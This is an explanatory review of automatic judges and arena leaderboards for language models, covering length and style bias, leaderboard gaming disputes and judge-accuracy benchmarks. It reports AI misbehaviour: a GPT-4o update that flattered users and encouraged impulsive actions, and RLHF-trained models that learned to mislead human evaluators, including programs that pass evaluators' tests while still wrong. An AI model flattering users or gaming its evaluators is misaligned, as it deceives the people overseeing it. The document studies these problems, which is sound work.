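AlpacaEval, another automatic benchmark, shows how agreement with people can lead developers to leave a judge's bias uncorrected. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the judge's own answers, and the model's score is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answers. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, the benchmark's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations but didn't correct for length, because they had found that people showed similar biases in the same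 data. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers to a degree that would probably not have worked with people.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how telling models to be concise or detailed changed their win rates. A preview version of GPT-4 was the baseline, so without an extra instruction its win rate was 50% by construction. The rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible.

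Their correction resembles style control, but they apply it to a judge's verdicts. They first fit a formula to those verdicts:

P(model wins) = 1/(1+exp(-(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + i)))

Here m is the gap in strength between the model and the baseline, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and i adjusts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The weight φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on that model. The tanh function reaches 0.76 at one standard deviation and only 0.96 at two, so extra length counts for less and less. Dubois and colleagues then set d to zero and recalculate the win rate, as if both models' answers were equally long.

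With the correction, the three versions of GPT-4 won 41.9%, 50% and 51.6% of their comparisons. On the leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and several open models that wrote long ones fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues then compared the corrected scores with Arena's ranking. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold). They also tried two simpler corrections, which reached 0.95 and 0.96, and treated the higher correlation of their own method as evidence in its favour.

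Validating a length correction against Arena's ranking is at least partly circular, because Arena's voters favoured long answers themselves and the ranking didn't yet include style control. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because they acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features at the expense of qualities such as factuality. Length is one of those surface features, so Arena is a strange standard for a correction that is supposed to remove its influence.

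Suppose, using invented numbers, that one unit of extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer and 0.25 to the log-odds that voters do. If the judge and the voters otherwise agree, the correction that best reproduces the voters' ranking reduces the judge's length preference to 0.25. Removing the preference entirely would match the votes less well, even if length had nothing to do with quality. A higher correlation with the votes can therefore show that the judge had overvalued length compared with voters, but not that the corrected judge weights length correctly.

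The experiment with concise and detailed answers avoids this circularity because it doesn't use votes. In it, one sentence in a model's prompt could change its score by 41 percentage points, and the correction reduced that swing to about 10 points. Some of the original swing may have been deserved, if the detailed answers were more useful.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula attributed the shortened answers' poor results to their length, and the estimated win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the weight on length lowered it to 12.2%. Comparing the metric's ranking of honest models with Arena's would not have revealed this weakness, however closely the two matched.

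### Why good correlations don't add up

It is tempting to assume that if a judge correlates well with votes, and votes correlate well with tests of knowledge, then the judge must correlate well with those tests too. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared eight leading models on Arena, on Arena-Hard and on two collections of standard benchmarks, LiveBench and HELM. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena, but its correlation with the standard benchmarks was lower than Arena's:

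| | Arena (human votes) | Arena-Hard (model judge) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |

This is mathematically unremarkable. If a is the correlation between judge and votes and b is the correlation between votes and a benchmark, the correlation between judge and benchmark can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.81 and b = 0.68, that can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.98. Apparently strong agreement with votes therefore guarantees very little about agreement with anything else.

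The table doesn't support much more than this, because with only eight models, the true correlation behind the 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. If the judge's departures from the votes were unrelated to what HELM measures, we would expect a correlation of 0.81 × 0.68, or 0.55, and the observed value is compatible with that. The data show that the judge's agreement with the voters couldn't settle whether it was worse than they were, but they don't show that it was worse.

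### Biases that voters don't share

Researchers can test whether a judge adds a bias of its own by having it decide the same pairs as people and measuring how strongly a feature predicts each set of verdicts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, did this for SciArena, the site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific papers. They used 12,249 pairs from 23 models, with votes from 102 researchers, and left out ties. Four freely available language models judged each pair in both orders.

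The table shows how a difference of one standard deviation in length changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding constant its citations and how much content it had that the other answer lacked:

| Who chose | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Researchers | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 |

The researchers' figure is not significantly different from zero, and its margin of error excludes anything above +1.0. Llama, Gemma and Qwen therefore can't have learned their preference for length from these votes. They may have learned it from other people's votes, since developers commonly use human feedback to turn a language model into an assistant. So a bias that looks like the judge's own on one dataset may have come from voters elsewhere.

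Training a model to judge may replace one bias with another. Skywork is the only one of the four models that its developers trained specifically to judge. It shows no preference for length, and Hou and colleagues suggest that this training could be why. But its bias against answers with many citations was far larger than the researchers', at 12.8 percentage points compared with 3.5.

A second dataset in the same paper gives nearly the opposite result for people. Raters with PhD-level training made 169 comparisons between two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A one-standard-deviation difference in length was associated with a 21.4-percentage-point increase in the human raters' preference for the longer answer, about twice the increase for Llama or Gemma. Hou and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the raters, the set-up and the answers. With so few comparisons and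 only two models, length may also have been correlated with something else that made one answer better. Whether a judge appears to exaggerate people's preference for length depends on which people it is compared with.

The human raters in that dataset also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 percentage points, while Llama and Gemma showed no clear penalty. The raters had access to the sources, unlike the judges. A mismatch can be a sign of an invented reference, so here the human votes contained useful information that the judges missed.

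Hou and colleagues warn that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can hide such differences. Their results are correlational and can't prove that length caused the verdicts. Still, telling the judges not to let length influence them left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged, which suggests that an instruction is not enough to remove the bias, whatever its cause.

Other judges differ just as much. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in five languages, compared their preference for longer answers with that of human raters. The preference was 11.3 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the human raters and 9.9 points stronger in Llama 3.3 70B, but about 2 points weaker in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. Across all judges, it was 4.7 points stronger on average. Some judges may therefore inherit a preference for length and exaggerate it, but this is not a general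 rule.

### Style against facts

Feuer and colleagues also tested what a judge punishes. They took the Arena-Hard answers of a small fine-tuned Llama model and altered them in four ways. The researchers changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone. It then judged the altered answers:

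| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland and repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

On this evidence, the judge penalized an irritating tone far more than a false statement. But the changes weren't equally large, because the sarcastic answers were deliberately obnoxious throughout, while the false ones had a single error in an otherwise unchanged text. Arena-Hard also measures how often an answer beats an older model's answer, and one with an error might still be the better of the two. The judge was a small, cheap model working on difficult questions, so it may also have missed many of the errors.

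Their other well-known result is weaker. When four model judges scored answers on several criteria, their style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. Correctness scores also had a correlation of 0.88 with the overall scores, so the result doesn't show that style alone decided them. A judge that favors an answer may give it high marks on every criterion, just as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers gave low marks on every criterion to answers they disliked.

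The judges in both tests date from 2024 or earlier. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated a set of standard bias tests in October 2026 with two judges from 2024 and five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their verbosity test used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of which was explained more clearly. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of the answers with extra text. Since a judge may give a different verdict when the same prompt is repeated, they subtracted the changes that occurred on plain repetition.

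The original version of this test pads only the worse answer, to see whether a judge then prefers it. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while the current judges penalized it and so appear unbiased in this version. But when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five current judges switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, even though they had been instructed to ignore length. The threshold for bias was at least five wrong changes in 100 beyond chance.

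It is debatable whether this is a bias. The better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a careful human reader might have switched too. Both answers were also correct, so the test can't show whether a current judge would choose a short false answer over a long true one. It does show that the length preference has reversed since the early judges, and that older findings about it may no longer hold.

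Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of the 2024 judges' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% of the current judges' verdicts. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still affected the current judges about as much as the older ones.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that a specialised judge can be more biased than the general model it was derived from. They told judges that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance. Perplexity Decider and Clef, which other companies derived from the same model to return probabilities instead of text, changed 26% and 27%. The extra training may be responsible, but so may the different form of the request or the lack of a written explanation before the verdict.

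A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still have the information needed for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran their 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the better-looking answer is worse. On those pairs, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the numbers that the judges compute internally while reading, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Some of this success came from cues such as length, but the classifier still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of nine surface features. With randomly shuffled labels, it reached 50.7%.

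The classifier's success suggests that better labels could improve a judge without making the underlying model more knowledgeable, though it doesn't prove that the judges used this information in their verdicts. On hh-rlhf, by contrast, the classifier gained almost nothing over the judges' own verdicts, and on arena votes it gained only about a percentage point once the verdicts were averaged over both orders.

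If current judges do penalize padding, validating them on votes could become more misleading as they improve. A judge that marks down wordy answers will agree less with voters who reward length, and a comparison based on votes could rank it below an older judge that also favors longer answers.

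## What happens when developers optimise their models for votes?

Developers use votes to grade finished models, to choose which version of a model to release and, in RLHF, to train the model itself. The last two uses give a model more of the qualities that win votes, including ones that don't improve its answers.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer makes several versions of a chatbot, tests each one on an arena and releases the version with the highest score. The score has three parts: the quality of the answers, a style that voters reward although it doesn't improve the answers, and luck in which voters and prompts the version happened to get. If these parts vary independently and follow bell curves with standard deviations q, s and l, the scores have a standard deviation of t = √(q² + s² + l²). On average, the winner then beats the average version by

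c × t = c × q²/t + c × s²/t + c × l²/t

where the terms on the right are the contributions of quality, style and luck. The factor c depends only on the number of versions, and is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. With invented values of 6 points for quality, 3 for style and 6 for luck, t is 9 and the winner's lead breaks down like this:

| Versions tested | Winner's lead | From quality | From style | From luck |
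|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The best of 50 versions gets four times as many points from style as the best of two. It's also a better model, so the selection has some value. Style's share of the lead stays at one ninth in this example, but it would grow if quality reached a ceiling while the versions could still become friendlier or wordier. The share is also larger if the versions vary more in tone than in knowledge. When q is 3 and s is 6, the best of ten gets 6.2 points from style and only 1.5 from quality.

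Once the developer releases the winner, new people vote on it. Chance affects their votes independently of the earlier ones, so the winner loses the points it gained by luck, but it keeps the points it gained from style because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but submitted a different version to LMArena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. After users raised questions, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta did attribute the Arena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" in its launch text, also quoted by Willison, but in a sentence praising Maverick's performance relative to its cost.

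LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that that version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to its ranking. Neowin reported that it ranked below months-old rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

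Meta answered that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. One of its executives denied manipulating scores. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta did not say that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena said Meta's reading of the policy was not what LMArena expected from developers, and that it was changing the policy.

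The drop shows that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from style, because the experimental version may also have been better at understanding requests. Style control could have removed some of the advantage from length and formatting, but not from emoticons or a friendly tone.

### Private tests and access to data

In the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused LMArena of letting a few large companies test many private versions and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers studied about two million battles and 243 public models, and found anonymous models by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025. To work out who had made an anonymous model, they asked the model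 itself, a method they admit is approximate. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard, and ten from Google.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the claims:

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy lets preferred developers test many versions and hide the weaker scores | Any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and the policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 |
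| In a simulation, picking the best version adds 50 to 100 points | The researchers chose the spread that produces this gain; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades to zero |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience |
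| Training on arena data raised a model's win rate by 112% | A model judge measured this on Arena-Hard, without human votes |

The two sides agree that developers could test several versions privately, but disagree about whether all developers knew this. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count only four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, and they had submitted all four for their own study. Academic labs may not have known about the option, or may have had fewer versions to test.

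LMArena is right that the simulation can't show how much private testing helps on its site. Singh and colleagues also report the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. By the formula above, the 100-point gain would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain about 27.

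LMArena's own figure, though, seems to cover little more than luck. By a rough calculation, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14. That gain fades as new votes come in. LMArena also states that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, but this is true only if voters reward nothing but quality. A version chosen for its style would keep that advantage however many people voted.

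The argument about the identical copies is mostly a misunderstanding. LMArena is right that chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. The researchers' point was that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this chance variation. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. That gap is about two standard errors, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

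The two sides' figures on data are closer than their dispute suggests. LMArena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, because the figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. The paper now gives 29.7% for such models and 8.9% for fully open ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%. The two sides still disagree about whether popular developers should receive so much more data.

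Arena data are valuable because prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of their data.

To find out how much training on arena data might help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model. Arena battles made up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from a general collection of instructions, maths and code. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the examples and 49.9% when it made up 70%. The increase from the lowest rate to the highest was 112% in relative terms.

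No person voted on these answers, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena. LMArena's founders had promoted Arena-Hard for its close match with human rankings, so it would be awkward for LMArena to dismiss the benchmark. But a judge can rank many models in roughly the right order and still exaggerate the effect of one change in training. Submitting the three copies to Arena would have been a better test.

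It's also unclear whether the copies learned to give better answers or just answers the judge prefers. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so the arena data apparently added no general knowledge. The data may still have taught the copies to handle the kinds of requests arena visitors make, and those visitors would have good reason to value that improvement.

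### Training on users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Like preference votes, these ratings measure whether the user liked an answer, although the user rates one answer without comparing it with another.

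OpenAI's early assessment was that the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with several other changes, weakened the model's main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the ratings.

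OpenAI's checks before launch failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later said this was the wrong decision. The trial measured approval through the same buttons and through side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that came from rewarding approval. A model judge validated on the same users' choices would probably have favoured the update too.

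*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training a model on human approval affects how well people judge the correctness of its answers. The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

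The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and ten engineering and computer science students. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two models, one with a reward model built on Arena votes and the other with a reward model built on people's ratings of such arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest test cases for each problem, which imitated the few simple checks that evaluators usually ran.

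RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
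| Programming, easy test cases | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote.

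The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The reading task was also hard to judge in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators did only somewhat better than guessing, and more time might have helped them. Only one of the three rewards came from Arena votes, though the other two produced the same pattern.

A judge that always agreed with these evaluators would have an agreement rate of 100% before and after RLHF, but its accuracy on the programs would fall from 69% to 54%. A developer who trains a model on approval therefore can't assume that a judge validated on the old model's answers will be as accurate on the new model's.

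### How few votes decide first place

Small advantages matter on an arena because the leading models are often nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two made the top two models swap places. In both votes, a leading GPT-4 model had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's vision leaderboard and 61 of 24,469 on Search Arena. Replacing people with a model judge didn't solve the problem, since removing nine of 49,938 machine verdicts also changed the leader.

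This fragility is different from bias. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that mattered most, and removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order. Their result means the top two models were too close to separate. Collecting more votes could separate them, or they could be declared tied. If a model leads because voters like its formatting, its lead may survive the removal of thousands of votes, and collecting more votes won't correct the bias.

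The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench was much more stable, and changing first place took 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions may be the reason. The wide score gaps between the six models could also explain it, because Huang and colleagues found that models with close scores switch places most easily.

Careless and hostile votes can also move models further down the ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that a model can move by up to five places if such votes make up 10% of the total.

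### What arenas have changed

LMArena, now called Arena, has tightened its rules in a way that directly addresses the Maverick case. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

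Arena also marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it had promised this only for models chosen from more than ten versions tested in parallel. New votes remove the luck from such a score but not any advantage from style. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially retired.

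Arena still lets developers test several private versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither measure. AutoEval, Arena's substitute for its voters, could make such trials even easier if developers can use it before release.

Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. It also has a commercial interest in working with them. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that it earns its revenue from paid evaluations for AI labs and other companies. It also said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, including for user preferences.

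Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. In June 2026 it introduced a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) using signs such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Both apply only to agents, so visitors' votes still decide ordinary text battles.

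Measures of behaviour can reward the wrong thing too. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well an agent accepts correction covered only the agent's actions after a user had corrected it. An agent therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and none if it made no mistakes. Arena now counts every turn that it can judge. In October it also corrected its measure of command-line errors, which had flagged some successful commands as failures, and began using a model judge to decide whether a command had failed.

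## How accurate are judges when the right answer is known?

Researchers have built benchmarks for judges from pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other isn't. Correctness can be checked without human votes, which a friendlier tone can sway, for example by running a program's tests. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the correct answer. On some of these benchmarks, the strongest judges of 2026 pick the correct answer about nine times out of ten, far more often than most judges did in 2024. But these judges agree with fewer than two thirds of Arena votes, hardly more than much weaker judges do.

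### Building pairs from an answer key

The recipe in *JudgeBench* works for any set of questions with an answer key or unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results):

1. A strong model, GPT-4o in the original version, answers each question several times.
2. A program checks every answer against the key or the tests.
3. The researchers drop the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.
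4. For each remaining question, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.
5. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order.

This produced 350 pairs. MMLU-Pro, a college-level exam with up to ten options per question, supplied 154 of them. Another 98 are reasoning puzzles, 56 are maths problems and 42 come from programming contests.

The program in step 2 sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its formatting. A judge could then have identified the "wrong" answer by its odd format without following the argument. To prevent this, the researchers also checked the answers with GPT-4o-mini and discarded those for which the two checks gave different results.

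Having one model write both the correct and incorrect answers makes it harder for a judge to score well on style alone. Suppose one model wrote all the correct answers as lists and a weaker model wrote all the incorrect ones as paragraphs. A judge that favours lists would score 100% without checking whether any answer was correct. If one model wrote both, lists should be about as common among the incorrect answers, and the same judge would score about 50%. A judge also can't gain by favouring its own writing, because it wrote either both answers or neither. Some clues to which answer is wrong may remain, since a failed attempt might ramble or contradict itself.

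The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs written by GPT-4o, but only 44.8% on 270 pairs built from its own answers. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's.

### Scoring both orders

Each pair yields two verdicts, which JudgeBench combines as follows:

| One order | Other order | Score |
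|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | Correct answer wins | Right |
| Correct answer wins | Tie | Right |
| Correct answer wins | Incorrect answer wins | Wrong |
| Tie | Tie | Wrong |
| Tie | Incorrect answer wins | Wrong |
| Incorrect answer wins | Incorrect answer wins | Wrong |

A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because its choice changes whenever the order does. A judge that flips a coin each time picks the correct answer in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that chooses at random among the two answers and a tie scores 33%. A judge that always picks the longer answer picks the same answer in both orders, so it scores about 50% if length is unrelated to correctness.

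This changes what some of the published scores mean. *JudgeBench* describes GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, but coin flips would have scored half that. PandaLM, an early model trained specifically to judge, scored 13.1%, which is worse than coin flips, probably because it contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed rather than because it preferred incorrect answers.

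Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result, and random guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested five, which scored between 59% and 64%, similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that small reward models can perform as well as much larger general models, but the scoring rule favours reward models because it never penalises them for inconsistency.

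### From GPT-4o to Kimi K3

The general models all judged with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells a judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers:

| Judge | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high | 80.9% |

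The last three rows are the most informative because the model and prompt stay the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. More reasoning raised the score by ten points, which suggests that many errors came from insufficient checking rather than missing knowledge.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer judges. Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on JudgeBench, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9% and Gemma 4 31B 88.3%. The test used only 154 pairs, so the margin of error for Kimi K3 is about four points either way. The 21 judges included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the best available judge may score higher.

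These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The smallest judge, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.1%, about what guessing would give if each pair counted only once. Such a weak model would be unlikely to score that high under the strict two-order rule, so Cao and colleagues probably used a more lenient one. Still, no judge could reach 93.5% by guessing under either rule.

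### Answers that ignore the instruction

*JudgeBench* ranks following the instruction above correctness, and correctness above style, because an accurate answer can still fail to do what the user asked. Its example is "1+1=2", which is true but useless as an answer to a question about the capital of Spain.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice when an answer doesn't follow the instruction. Many of its adversarial pairs contain one answer that follows the instruction and one that a model wrote for a closely related instruction. In an invented example, someone asks for questions to put to a job candidate, and the wrong answer is a polished set of answers to common interview questions. In one part of the benchmark, a weaker model wrote the correct answer and a stronger model wrote the wrong one, so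 the wrong one tended to look better.

Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4 did best but still scored well below expert human raters. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between judges. Combining better prompts improved GPT-4's score by 10%.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that freely available judges still do poorly on such pairs, though many of the judges they tested were much weaker than the best models available. On IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark for the same skill, Cao and colleagues' judges averaged 54.7%, their lowest average on any of 17 datasets. Kimi K3 scored highest at 73.8%, about 20 points below its JudgeBench score. Tracking several requirements may be harder for judges than checking one final answer, but some of the labels may also be more debatable than an answer key.

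### Setting style against correctness

JudgeBench is designed to keep style out of the comparison, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies style to measure how much it matters. It contains 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. In chat, code and maths, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people confirmed that the errors were there. GPT-4o also rewrote each correct and incorrect answer to produce three versions: a short summary, detailed plain text and detailed text with formatting.

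Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them both answers have the same style, in three the correct answer has the richer style, and in three the incorrect one does. The table shows how often three reward models scored the correct answer higher, together with an imaginary judge that looks only at style:

| Judge | Correct answer richer | Same style | Incorrect answer richer |
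|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Style only | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Skywork had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than chance when the incorrect answer had the richer style, picking the correct answer in only 28.4% of these comparisons in maths and 30.7% in code. SOLAR did better when the correct answer was plainer, so not all reward models are biased towards elaborate answers.

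The two weights from the earlier reward-model example, wₐ for accuracy and wₛ for style, make it possible to estimate the balance between them:

wₐ + wₛ = ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09 when the correct answer is richer, and

wₐ − wₛ = ln(0.466/0.534) = −0.14 when the incorrect answer is richer.

This gives Skywork an accuracy weight of 0.98 and a style weight of 1.11. When the styles are equal, the formula depends only on accuracy and predicts 73% correct choices, close to the actual 74.7%. For Nemotron, the weights are 0.85 and 0.60. These values are rough because they pool four very different domains and treat every style difference as equally large. But they show that a reward model can give style about as much weight as correctness, as in the invented example.

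In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause to the end of the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models trained on 60,000 examples from each of four datasets. The model trained on Arena votes from 2023 had the lowest average accuracy, at 52.2%, barely above guessing, while the one trained on hh-rlhf reached 60.1%. Both datasets consist of human votes, so the use of votes can't explain the difference. Safety makes up a quarter of the RM-Bench average, so a dataset with more examples about harmful requests may have an advantage.

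Scoring correctness separately from verbosity didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward does this, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped in maths and code. The scores differed clearly only in safety, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

Cao and colleagues used only the most extreme comparison from RM-Bench, which pairs a plain correct answer with a formatted incorrect one. Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer 30B picked the correct answer 83.6% of the time. The average was 65.1%, and Mistral Small 24B scored 29.7%. So the best current judges resist style much better than the 2024 reward models did, but not all newer models do.

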